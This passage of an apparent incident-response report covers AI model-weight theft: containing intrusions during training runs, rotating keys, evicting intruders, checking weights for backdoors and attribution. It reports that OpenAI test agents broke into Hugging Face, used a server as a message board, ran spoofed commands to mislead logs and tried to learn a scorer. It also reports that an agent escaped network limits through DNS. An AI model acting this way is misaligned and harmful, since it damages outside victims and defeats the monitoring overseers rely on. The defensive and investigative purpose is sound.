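|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run that is using Artifactory as a message board; on-call staff let the run continue |
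| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator control of Artifactory; it takes the server offline and preserves its storage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity requests leads OpenAI to another ExploitGym run |
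| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' outside storage account and contacts Hugging Face, which has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Identification came nine days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face and 23 days after OpenAI's June alert. The June responders correctly traced the activity to a scheduled test but wrongly concluded that it wasn't an intrusion. An approved job can still be one. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and that the leaders of its incident response hadn't known about the message board.

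Neither company could have resolved the case alone. OpenAI's agents had shared one Artifactory credential, so OpenAI couldn't use it to tell which agent had done what, and Hugging Face saw only an unknown attacker. The matching credentials mostly established that both companies were seeing the same intruder, since two separate intruders are unlikely to hold the same secret strings. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same storage account in its own investigation. A developer that finds a suspicious address or account in its logs should ask the owner about it early, if it can do so without alerting the thief.

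#### What stayed uncertain

The agents' motive is still in dispute, even though investigators could read their reasoning. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gave a similar account. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. If motive is this hard to establish with transcripts, investigators should claim little about the motive of a human thief who left no record of their reasoning.

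The transcripts were not fully reliable. METR found that about 7% of those it evaluated contained successful small-scale spoofing, where an agent had run a different command from the one it appeared to run. OpenAI said that none of the tampering attempts it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the logs accurately recorded misleading commands. Either way, investigators need to check transcripts against records that the agent couldn't alter, such as the victim's.

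METR's investigation was also limited. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and returned twice, partly because they had reported gaps in the first sets of transcripts. They ended with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but said that a small fraction of the activity was still missing. They did not examine OpenAI's investigation or see its report before publication. OpenAI could redact what they wrote, although METR said that it had disclosed any redaction important to its conclusions. Nobody outside Hugging Face appears to have published a full examination of its logs.

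The damage findings vary in strength, and the difference lies in the records behind them:

- Network flow logs ruled out bulk extraction from one internal database, according to noze. This is evidence of absence, though only for bulk extraction.
- Hugging Face's published software matched its expected hashes, which is good evidence that nobody altered it.
- OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run a test image that agents had replaced with their own. The strength of that finding depends on download records from a server on which agents had run commands.
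- Noze reported that a review found no unauthorised code branches at Hugging Face, yet OpenAI described agents modifying a private repository on a branch that someone later deleted. The two fit together if the review covered only what remained.

Even the central finding, that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, changed. In the version of the report that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the five datasets held solutions to the tests. In Schneier's version, their names and files "suggest a connection" to the tests. Schneier's version is probably later, because it includes a clarification about Modal that Forlini reported Hugging Face had "quietly" added on 29 July. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argued that revising an account is fine but changing it silently is a failure, because a dated correction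 shows what the investigators knew and when.

### Storm-0558: a theft known only from its use

A 2023 case is a closer parallel to a weight theft, because the thief stole a secret file that could be copied and used elsewhere. Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group it linked to China, obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. The group forged tokens that also opened business and government mailboxes because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major breaches, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed mail logs that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive licences.

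The forged tokens proved that the group had the key, but nobody could say how or when the group got it. In September 2023 Microsoft said the group had probably stolen it from a crash dump, a saved copy of a program's memory. By its account, a system crash in April 2021 had left the key in the dump, and staff had moved the dump to the corporate network, where the group had compromised an engineer's account. It said it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft because of its log retention policies.

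Microsoft later failed to find any crash dump containing the key. According to the Board, the company acknowledged in November 2023 that its published account was inaccurate but did not correct it until March 2024. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and an attacker with a quantum computer, and was still working through them nine months after the discovery. When the Board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

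The Board recommended that cloud providers keep customers' audit logs for at least six months by default. That would help customers find misuse, but if the theft took place in 2021, six months of logs would have expired long before anyone looked. A checkpoint loses its value sooner than a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, but it probably stays valuable for longer than most flow records are kept. A developer that logs reads of its checkpoint folders should therefore keep those logs for years.

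The table sets out how well the main findings in a weight-theft investigation survive the loss of records.

| Finding | What can establish it | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Access: someone reached the weights | Read logs; requests for decryption keys | Well, if logging was on and someone stored the logs beyond the intruder's reach; otherwise hardly at all |
| Copying: someone duplicated them | Byte counts; staged files; memory images | Unevenly; some counters vanish within minutes, while snapshots may keep a deleted staging copy |
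| Departure: a copy left | Flow records; cloud providers' command logs; door and drive records | Poorly after a few weeks, and not at all for a route that nobody logged |
| Completeness: how much left | The list of parts read, compared with total egress | Usually as an upper limit only, which compression makes less reassuring |
| Identity: who did it | Credentials, tools or accounts that match another victim's records | Often improves with time, because other victims' evidence may arrive late |
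| Later use: someone is using a stolen copy | Hashes or watermarks in a copy that turns up | Doesn't depend on access logs, but may take years or never appear, and can prove a theft without showing how it happened |

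## Whether to watch, isolate or pause when a training run is under way

Investigators may need months to reconstruct an intrusion, but responders have to contain it within hours. Containing an intrusion means stopping it from going further, short of removing the intruder. Choosing containment measures is harder during a training run, because some of the strongest would also stop tens of thousands of GPUs.

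### The options, from mildest to most severe

No published standard appears to rank these measures for a training cluster. The assessments below are based on how such clusters work, not on tested cases.

| Option | What it stops | What it costs | Evidence it destroys | Does it warn the intruder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch quietly | Nothing | No GPU time, but the weights may leave meanwhile | None, though old logs keep expiring | No, if responders stay off company channels |
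| Cap egress | Nothing outright; it slows bulk transfers | Slower backups and uploads | Almost none | Perhaps; it looks like congestion |
| Cut egress | Transfers over those connections | Backups, software downloads and partners' access | Live connections | Yes, within minutes |
| Freeze access to checkpoints | New reads of stored weights | Evaluation and research jobs | Little; the log can still record refused reads | Yes, at the next attempt |
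| Isolate part of the cluster | Activity spreading from those machines | Any synchronised job that uses them | Live connections; memory survives if the machines stay on | Usually |
| Save and pause the run | New checkpoints, and anything hiding inside the job | About $6 million a day for 100,000 GPUs, plus the delay | GPU memory, once the processes exit | Perhaps not at first |
| Shut everything down | All activity on the developer's machines | Training, research and customers' service | Everything in memory | Yes |

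Responders should list the open connections on the suspect machines before taking any measure that breaks them. Some malware deletes itself when it loses contact with its operator, so breaking connections can also erase files.

Pausing the run does little to stop a theft from storage, because an intruder can go on copying saved checkpoints while the GPUs are idle. A pause helps if the intruder is working from inside the job, if the next checkpoint will be much more valuable than the last, or if responders need the machines. Pausing should be the first step when the suspect is an AI agent that the run is training, because stopping the run also stops the agent.

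Blocking outbound network traffic protects the files directly and may barely disrupt the run. A pre-training job, the first and longest stage of training, normally reads its text from storage inside the cluster and doesn't need the internet. The block has to cover copies between cloud accounts, and it doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a hard drive.

A freeze on checkpoint access needs an exception for the training run, which has to save its progress and reload it after a crash. If the intruder is using the run's own account, the exception lets the intruder in too, so responders should give the run a new credential before relying on the freeze.

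### How to pause a run safely

In synchronised training, the GPUs exchange results at every step, so the whole job waits for the slowest machine. If a node drops out, the job normally fails and restarts from the last checkpoint with a spare node in its place. A run on 100,000 GPUs uses 12,500 eight-GPU nodes, so an operator that keeps 1% in reserve has 125 spares, enough to replace 40 suspect nodes but not 400. If there are too few spares, engineers must either redistribute the checkpoint over fewer machines or wait.

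Large training runs often stop for innocent reasons. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours. Responders can therefore remove suspect nodes during an ordinary restart without alerting an intruder who is watching the job queue. A day-long pause needs a cover story, such as a storage fault.

Simply killing the job wastes work. If it saves a checkpoint every four hours, a stop at a random moment loses two hours on average, which at $2.50 per GPU-hour is $500,000. An orderly stop takes longer but loses almost nothing, and it could go like this:

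1. Turn off automatic restarts and clean-up scripts, and stop the scheduler from giving the job's nodes to anyone else.
2. Create a new storage area with a new encryption key that two or three named people can use. If the system allows it, let the job write there but not read.
3. Let the job finish its current step and save a checkpoint. Record its hash and keep backup software from copying it elsewhere.
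4. Hold the processes in place while responders copy memory from the nodes they have chosen.
5. Release the nodes, suspect ones last.

The second step matters because the last checkpoint is a new copy of the weights, and probably the best version of the model so far. If the job saves it to the usual folder, an intruder who can already read that folder can copy it too. The checkpoint belongs in the inventory of copies as soon as it is saved.

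If responders suspect the storage system itself, the job can write its checkpoint to the nodes' local drives. A 12 TB checkpoint spread over 12,500 nodes takes only about 1 GB on each. Each piece needs a duplicate on another node, because losing one piece could make the checkpoint unusable, and staff have to collect the pieces before reinstalling those machines. The alternative is to give up the training done since the last good checkpoint.

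The fourth step can fail because PyTorch, the software many developers use for training, by default times out when GPUs wait more than ten minutes for one another. Copying a single node's memory can take 17 minutes, so the waiting processes could exit and free their GPU memory before the copy is done. A developer should build a "hold" command into its training code and rehearse it before a run starts. It should also warn the data centre's operators before pausing, since a cluster of this size may draw well over 100 megawatts and a sudden drop in demand can strain power equipment.

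Responders should work in a different order during reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from scored attempts. The training servers keep sending updated weights to inference servers, which may be running code and using tools. Because the inference servers hold fresh copies of the model and are more likely to have a route to the internet, responders should stop them first and then save the state of the training servers.

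### When watching makes sense

An intruder who has been inside for months probably has several ways back in. If responders disable one account, the intruder learns about the investigation and switches to another that the responders haven't found. Experienced teams therefore often watch until they have listed every foothold, then close them all at once. When the intruder is reading staff email, this delay is usually reasonable, because another week of messages adds little to the months of email already stolen.

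Waiting to remove intruders all at once can still go wrong. The Democratic National Committee found intruders in its network in late April 2016, and its contractor CrowdStrike removed them in one coordinated clean-up around 10 June. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in that year's election, found that Russian officers appeared to have stolen thousands of emails from the committee's mail server between about 25 May and 1 June. The clean-up may have needed that much preparation, but the worst loss happened during the preparation.

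Watching an intruder is riskier when model weights are at stake, because a single transfer can take everything. Suppose that cutting off access at once removes the intruder completely half the time, that watching for ten days first raises this to 90%, and that an intruder who remains eventually steals the weights half the time. Cutting off access at once then ends in theft in 25% of cases. If each day of watching carries a 5% chance of theft, the chance of losing the weights within the ten days is 40%, and the total rises to 43% when later theft by intruders who remain is included. On these assumptions, watching is better only if the daily chance of theft is below about 2.3%.

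Responders can lower the daily chance of theft and still watch the intruder by cutting off the weight storage, blaming maintenance, and continuing to monitor email, laptops and other systems. Isolation is mainly needed for machines that can reach the weights, so responders can usually keep watching the rest. The outage may still alert a careful intruder, but scheduled maintenance is common enough that many would wait for it to end.

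Responders can cap egress if cutting it off entirely would be too conspicuous. A link capped at 10 megabits per second carries at most 108 GB a day, so copying 1 TB would take over nine days. A heavily compressed copy of 144 GB would take about 32 hours. Responders would therefore have roughly a day to watch, provided the cap covers every route out and they have correctly judged how small a useful copy could be.

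Watching a machine that can reach the weights is defensible only if responders can see outgoing traffic as it happens and can cut it within minutes, using a method they have already tested. Lawyers also need to agree. NIST warned in its 2012 guidance that an organisation that knowingly lets an intrusion continue may be liable if the intruder uses its machines to attack others.

Once investigators confirm that an intruder has taken a complete copy of the weights, the case for watching becomes stronger again, because another day of observation may help identify the thief. The developer should first isolate its other models and any newer checkpoint.

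### Comparing idle GPUs with the possible loss

At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, pausing a training run that uses 100,000 GPUs costs $250,000 an hour, or $6 million a day. Let q be the chance that a transfer is still in progress and L the value to the developer of keeping the part of the weights that hasn't left. A measure that would certainly stop the transfer is worth taking if q × L is greater than its cost. If L is $1 billion, a one-day pause breaks even at a q of 0.6%.

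Theft can be likely even when an ongoing transfer is unlikely, because a fast transfer may finish before anyone reacts. The table gives the share of a 1 TB copy that has been transferred by the time responders cut the connection.

| Speed | 1 hour after the transfer starts | 2.5 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | All | All | All |
| 1 Gbit/s | 45% | All | All |
| 100 Mbit/s | 4.5% | 11% | 54% |
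| 11 GB a day (90 days in total) | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A quick decision matters most at the transfer rates in the middle rows. At 10 Gbit/s, cutting the connection after an hour protects only later checkpoints and other models. At 11 GB a day, a thief gets almost nothing more during an hour's discussion and about 1% of the model during a day's.

The weights that haven't yet been copied are usually worth more than their share of the bytes. A model missing half its weights doesn't run, so stopping a transfer halfway may protect most of the value. Stopping it near the end protects less, since a well-funded thief with almost all the layers could probably train replacements for the rest. L also leaves out the harm a thief could do to other people with the model, which is a good reason to stop the transfer sooner than the calculation alone would justify.

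An egress cut can stop most transfers for far less than a pause costs, so a pause may not be worthwhile even when q is above the break-even figure of 0.6%. Suppose that q is 10% and that a four-hour cut stops nine transfers in ten while idling 5% of the GPUs. The cut costs $50,000 and prevents an expected loss of $90 million, leaving $10 million from routes it didn't cover. If a pause would prevent a quarter of that, it would save $2.5 million but cost $6 million a day. With these numbers, the developer should cut egress and let the run continue.

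Different facts can reverse that conclusion. If L is $10 billion, the same pause prevents $25 million in expected losses and is worth about four days of lost training. A pause is also easier to justify if responders can't cut the line or if they find the intruder on the machines running the job.

The $6 million measures wasted work, because a developer that pauses a run often pays for the GPUs anyway. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud agreements over seven to ten years. Most of the agreements are noncancelable, and some of the money is due "regardless of actual usage".

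A pause can cost more in lost sales than in idle hardware. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $183 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, each day's delay costs about $18 million in sales. Together with the idle GPUs, this brings the cost of a day's pause to $24 million and raises the break-even q from 0.6% to 2.4%, still assuming that L is $1 billion. Shutting everything down would put much of the existing revenue at risk, so it makes sense only if responders no longer trust any of their systems.

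### The pauses of 2026

No developer appears to have said publicly that it stopped a training run because it suspected weight theft. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 had other causes, but they show how such decisions work in practice.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately paused inference with frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It restored a narrower and more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, both because of the break-in and because early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking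 abilities.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run paused for longer while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

OpenAI aims to issue its new alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity by a model. If an alert suggests that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. A developer could apply the same rule to an unexplained read of a checkpoint, but cut off egress by default instead of pausing. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly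 20% to the inference computing it covers.

A month later the company missed that target. On 20 September an agent in a training run found that the environment's DNS server, which translates web names into addresses, could reach the public internet, and used the server to send questions to an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system detected the activity after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

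The questions were tiny and no weights left, but at 1 Gbit/s a thief could have sent a 1 TB model in that time. The alarm worked, and the delay came from the stop procedure, which OpenAI has since revised. Its reviewers had also misread some alerts in other cases. Mediafax says they sometimes assumed that an agent hadn't reached the outside because it didn't get the information it wanted, although its requests had gone out. An investigator could make the same mistake with a connection that returned an error, since stolen data only has to travel outwards.

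OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days counting from the day of the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause was shorter because OpenAI decided on it later. The company abandoned the affected model and planned a fresh run because it regarded the agent's behaviour as misalignment. After a theft, a developer would have no such reason to discard a run unless someone had also altered the weights.

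Anthropic's delay is more relevant because its purpose was to prevent weight theft. The company disclosed in its listing prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that it had put off pre-training a new frontier base model to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the length of the delay as "more than a month" and quotes the warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

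On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches treats this as the delay already disclosed in the prospectus, probably correctly, since the length and stated purpose match. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said neither a security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, which should make a later intrusion easier to contain.

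He called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when the work is done, but accepts that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

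Anthropic postponed the start of training, though NDTV describes the delay as a pause. At the assumed rate, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for six weeks would cost $252 million, but Anthropic presumably used its machines for other work. Because training had not started, it had no running job to stop, no last checkpoint to hide and no memory to copy. A developer that finds an intruder partway through a run has to deal with all three, and may have only minutes to decide what to do.

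## Replacing keys, removing the intruder and checking the weights before restart

Cutting off outbound network traffic or pausing a training run limits the losses for a while, but the intruder may still have working passwords and hidden programs on the developer's machines. Before training restarts, responders have to evict the intruder by removing every foothold and credential the intruder holds. They also have to check the model's weights for tampering, because an intruder who could read a checkpoint may have been able to alter it too.

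### What replacing an encryption key achieves

Developers can protect stored checkpoints with envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and a master key encrypts the data key. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes a procedure in which the machine saving a file generates a data key, encrypts the file with it, asks a central key service to encrypt the data key, and stores the encrypted key with the file. To read the file, a machine sends the encrypted key to the service, gets the plain data key back and decrypts the file itself. The master key never leaves the service. Google recommends a new data key for every write, so a checkpoint in 512 files could have 512 data keys under one master key.

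An account with permission to use the master key can still open every old checkpoint after the key is replaced, a step known as rotation. The key service keeps the old versions of the key so that old files stay readable, and it picks the right version automatically. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its guide *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* that rotation does not re-encrypt any data or reduce the harm from a stolen data key.

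| What the intruder has | Effect of rotating the master key | Effect of re-encrypting files with new data keys |
|---|---|---|
| An account that may use the master key | None | None until someone disables the account |
| Data keys, but not yet the files | None | Makes the stolen keys useless, once staff delete the old encrypted files |
| The master key itself | Protects new files only | Protects old files too, if the new data keys use a new master key |
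| A decrypted copy, or the encrypted files and their data keys | None | None |

The situation in the second row is more common than it sounds, because any machine that loads a checkpoint holds the data keys in its memory. Responders should therefore assume that an intruder on a node has the keys to every file that node read.

AWS recommends against rotating master keys unless a rule requires it, because the old versions are kept, while Google recommends rotating them regularly and after a suspected incident. Rotation helps only if the master key leaked. That is unlikely when the key management service never releases the key, but Microsoft's loss of a signing key to Storm-0558 shows that such keys do leak.

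Re-encryption means reading and rewriting each file. Rewriting 200 checkpoints of 12 TB at 100 GB per second takes nearly seven hours. The job also fills the access logs with bulk reads and puts new data keys in memory, so responders should save the logs first and run the job only on rebuilt machines.

### Mapping every credential

CISA published its fullest public instructions for removing a state intruder in May 2021. It wrote *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* for federal agencies whose networks Russian intelligence had entered through SolarWinds' network-monitoring software.

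It tells responders to list every credential that was on a compromised machine, treat each system those credentials opened as compromised, list the credentials there, and repeat. On a training cluster the list grows quickly, because nodes often share home directories and an administrator on one node may be able to read the keys in all of them.

| Credential | Where an intruder might find it | Why it is hard to replace |
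|---|---|---|
| Staff logins and SSH keys | Laptops, home directories | Many machines may accept the same key |
| Service accounts | Scripts, configuration files | Nobody is sure what will break |
| Job tokens | Memory of running jobs | They expire soon, but anyone who can submit a job gets a new one |
| Node identities | Each node's disk | They return if someone stored them in the node's image |
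| Signing keys | Login servers, the scheduler | Every machine that trusts them has to switch |
| Suppliers' keys | Partners' systems | The supplier has to act too |

Signing keys matter most because their holder can forge other credentials. Slurm clusters commonly use one secret shared by all nodes, and anyone who has it can pose as any user. Kubernetes can't revoke a single client certificate, so responders have to replace the certificate authority that signed it.

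### Closing footholds before replacing keys

CISA's guidance insists on a fixed order. In condensed form, it is:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Reset the account that signs login tickets, twice.
3. Remove known malware, check network equipment and rebuild altered machines.
4. Replace all the other secrets.
5. Clean the cloud accounts and restart every server and workstation.
6. Check each step, reconnect and watch for the intruder's return.

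Responders can replace the signing account's key early because the network is already offline, so the intruder can't steal the new one. A developer that stays online should remove the intruder's footholds before replacing the key.

SecurityWeek put the disconnection at three to five days. Going offline for that long would cost a company with Anthropic's revenue roughly $550 million to $900 million in sales if its service to customers also went down. A developer would more likely disconnect its training and research networks and rebuild the inference servers in groups.

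If responders replace the keys while the intruder is still inside, the intruder can take the new ones. Suppose a team replaces 5,000 credentials in random order over three days, and the intruder holds one that can read the store where staff put the new secrets. On average, the intruder could read 2,500 of the replacements before the team replaced that credential. The team should first revoke every credential that can read the store, then replace the rest at the same time.

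An incomplete key rotation can leave attackers with access, as happened with Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole a privileged token in late February 2026, and the Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March. On 19 March the attackers used access they had kept to publish a version of Trivy that stole its users' passwords and keys. The team removed it within hours, but on 22 March the attackers published more malicious versions and exposed Aqua's internal code.

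Aqua attributes the failed rotation to credentials that the team missed. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, adds that the team didn't revoke the credentials simultaneously, so an attacker with a valid token could have taken new secrets over a few days. Both explanations may be true. A better inventory would have caught the missed credentials, and revoking all the credentials at once would have prevented an attacker from using a valid token to take new secrets.

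### Cloudflare's replacement of 5,000 credentials

Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, gives an unusually detailed account of a mass credential replacement in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas). A breach at its login provider, Okta, in October 2023 exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. The company replaced all but four, which staff wrongly believed were unused. An intruder began trying those four on 14 November and got into the company's internal wiki and bug database. The intruder read tickets about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, created an ordinary-looking account and later installed a remote-control tool.

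An alert revealed the intruder to Cloudflare on 23 November, and the intruder's last known activity was the next morning. After the eviction, Cloudflare began replacing credentials on 27 November, and the emergency effort lasted until 5 January, almost six weeks. Staff replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled every machine in the global network. The security company CrowdStrike found no intruder activity that Cloudflare had missed. Prince and colleagues don't say how long it took to replace the credentials alone, or what the work cost.

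Missing four credentials out of thousands was enough to give the intruder access. The safest way to handle a credential that seems unused is to revoke it and see whether anything breaks.

An alarm on every attempt to use a revoked key can reveal that an intruder has returned. The Trivy attackers struck again after 18 days, and Cloudflare's intruder appeared 27 days after the Okta breach. CISA allows 60 days for tightening administrators' accounts after an eviction, and that would be a reasonable minimum for close monitoring. A state intelligence service can wait longer. Alder quotes CISA's warning that the SolarWinds intruders had shown "extreme patience with follow-on activity".

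### Rebuilding nodes and checking their firmware

CISA advises reinstalling any machine the intruder altered, but accepts that a machine may not need it if the intruder only read its data. On a training cluster it is simpler to reinstall everything, since nodes normally start from a few standard images. This works only if those images and the server that distributes them are uncompromised. Staff should build the images on a machine outside the compromised network, from code and packages whose hashes match records from before the intrusion.

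Reinstallation doesn't change firmware, the software built into a server's main board, GPUs, network cards and drives. A server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators restart or reinstall it remotely. An intruder who controls it can keep access after a reinstallation and tamper with the new system. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), lists these controllers and the start-up firmware as separate threats. The controllers usually sit on their own management network, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* identifies such networks as a route for stealing weights, so an egress cut has to cover them.

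For network equipment, CISA recommends comparing firmware hashes with the manufacturer's and, where possible, loading a clean copy even if they match. The comparison can fail because a compromised device can report whatever hash the intruder chooses.

Hardware attestation addresses this weakness. The chip holds a private key from the factory, and code that nobody can change measures the firmware as the chip starts. A checking server sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurements. The server verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the published values. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have supported this since the H100.

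A valid attestation response shows that a genuine chip started with a particular firmware version. It doesn't show that the firmware is free of flaws, that nobody exploited it after start-up, or what the chip was running last month. It covers the operating system and training code only if the server measures those too. The response may also come from a genuine chip in a different machine. Physical access weakens the guarantee further. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors using inexpensive equipment attached to the server's memory.

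Attestation is still worth using, especially if the key service releases data keys only to machines that pass. A stolen password alone would then not open a checkpoint. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* lists such hardware-bound decryption among the protections in a European specification.

Cloudflare went further with equipment in a Brazilian data centre that the intruder had tried and failed to reach. It returned the equipment to the manufacturers, who found nothing, and replaced it anyway. Replacing 100,000 GPUs at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, so a developer could replace only a few suspect machines.

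### Checking for altered weights, data and code

An intruder with write access could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model sees a trigger. Most thieves have little reason to do this, because altering the files risks discovery, but a state service that wants to sabotage the model has more reason.

The simplest check is to compare each checkpoint's hash with the one the training system recorded when it saved the file. This works only if the intruder couldn't reach the stored hashes. A match doesn't rule out changes made before the save, such as an edit to the weights in GPU memory. Inference servers hold converted copies with different hashes, so staff should recreate those copies from a checked original.

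Replaying part of a training run can catch some earlier changes to the weights. Engineers load one checkpoint, repeat the training with the same data, code and random seeds, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. An exact match means nothing outside the recorded inputs changed the weights. This works only if the training system was built to be reproducible, because GPUs that add numbers in a different order get slightly different totals, and the differences grow. Google used reproducible replay to find faulty chips when it trained its first Gemini models. A mismatch may therefore come from a faulty chip's errors, which Guo and Tomlinson call silent data corruption, rather than from an intruder.

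If a training run on 100,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every four hours, replaying one interval between checkpoints costs about $1 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. If the intruder had access for 30 days, replaying all 180 intervals would cost $180 million, as much as retraining from a checkpoint saved before the intrusion. Replay therefore makes sense only for selected intervals, such as those when the suspect account had administrator rights on the nodes. A cheaper check is to measure how much each layer changed between consecutive checkpoints, which would expose a crude edit but probably not a careful one.

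If the data is poisoned or the code has been altered, replay will also give the same poisoned weights every time, so both need to be compared separately with outside records. Reading the code's change history isn't enough, because attackers can forge it. The Trivy attackers copied the authors, dates and messages of genuine changes onto 75 malicious ones. The forgeries were detected because they lacked the originals' digital signatures and because changes dated years earlier built on code from March 2026.

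In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, though the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. Comparing hashes will catch documents that an intruder added after staff first hashed the dataset, but not those added earlier. Ordinary behaviour tests will usually miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

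### Choosing a checkpoint and restarting

Which checkpoint to use depends on what the intruder could write to. If the records show only read access, the run can continue from the checkpoint saved at the pause. If the intruder could write to checkpoint storage but not to the training nodes, the run can continue from any checkpoint that matches its outside hash, as long as the data and code also match.

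An intruder with administrator rights on the nodes could have altered the weights before the system hashed them, so the developer can only trust checkpoints saved before the intruder arrived. The intruder may have arrived well before the earliest trace, so the developer needs to go back further than that trace, and each extra day costs about $6 million in repeated training. If investigators can't date the arrival, executives have to choose between losing a lot of work and using a model they can't fully vouch for.

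Reasonable conditions for restarting are:

- responders have closed every known foothold, and the latest search of the logs found no new ones;
- every credential that can reach the weights, the secrets store or the scheduler dates from after the eviction;
- the nodes run rebuilt images, and their firmware has passed its checks;
- the starting checkpoint, data and code match records from outside the compromised network;
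- logging of checkpoint reads and limits on egress are working;
- staff have tested the procedure for stopping the run again.

The run can restart on part of the cluster first, while investigators keep working. CISA leaves the decision to reconnect to senior leaders, based on their confidence in the work done, and asks responders to give them a written assessment of the remaining risk. For a training run, that assessment should list the copies of the weights, the machines and the days that the checks didn't cover.

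## Attributing the intrusion with intelligence agencies and law enforcement

Responders can remove an intruder without knowing who it was, and often have to. The intruder's identity matters more afterwards, because prosecutors and foreign ministries need it before they can act. The developer's own records rarely reveal it, so outside organizations contribute more to attribution than to any other part of the investigation.

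### How investigators build an attribution

Rid and Buchanan (2014) argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is a process of reducing uncertainty at three levels, not a technical puzzle that forensic evidence either solves or doesn't. The tactical level concerns how the intruders got in and what they did, the operational level concerns the wider campaign and the kind of group that could run it, and the strategic level concerns who was responsible and why. Investigators can be almost certain at the tactical level and still unable to conclude much at the strategic level.

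"Attributing Cyber Attacks" (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) argues that "attribution is what states make of it". The result depends on the skill, time and money a government invests, the political stakes, and the traces the intruders left.

| Clue | What it can suggest | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Malware that investigators have seen only one group use | Groups buy, steal and copy each other's tools |
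| Infrastructure | Servers, domains or payment accounts from an earlier intrusion | Several groups may rent or hijack the same server |
| Timing | Working hours and public holidays | Many countries share a time zone; software can run at any hour |
| Targets | What the intruder searched for and ignored | Many parties want the same weights |
| Intelligence from elsewhere | Intercepted messages, informants, other victims' evidence | The developer may be unable to check it |

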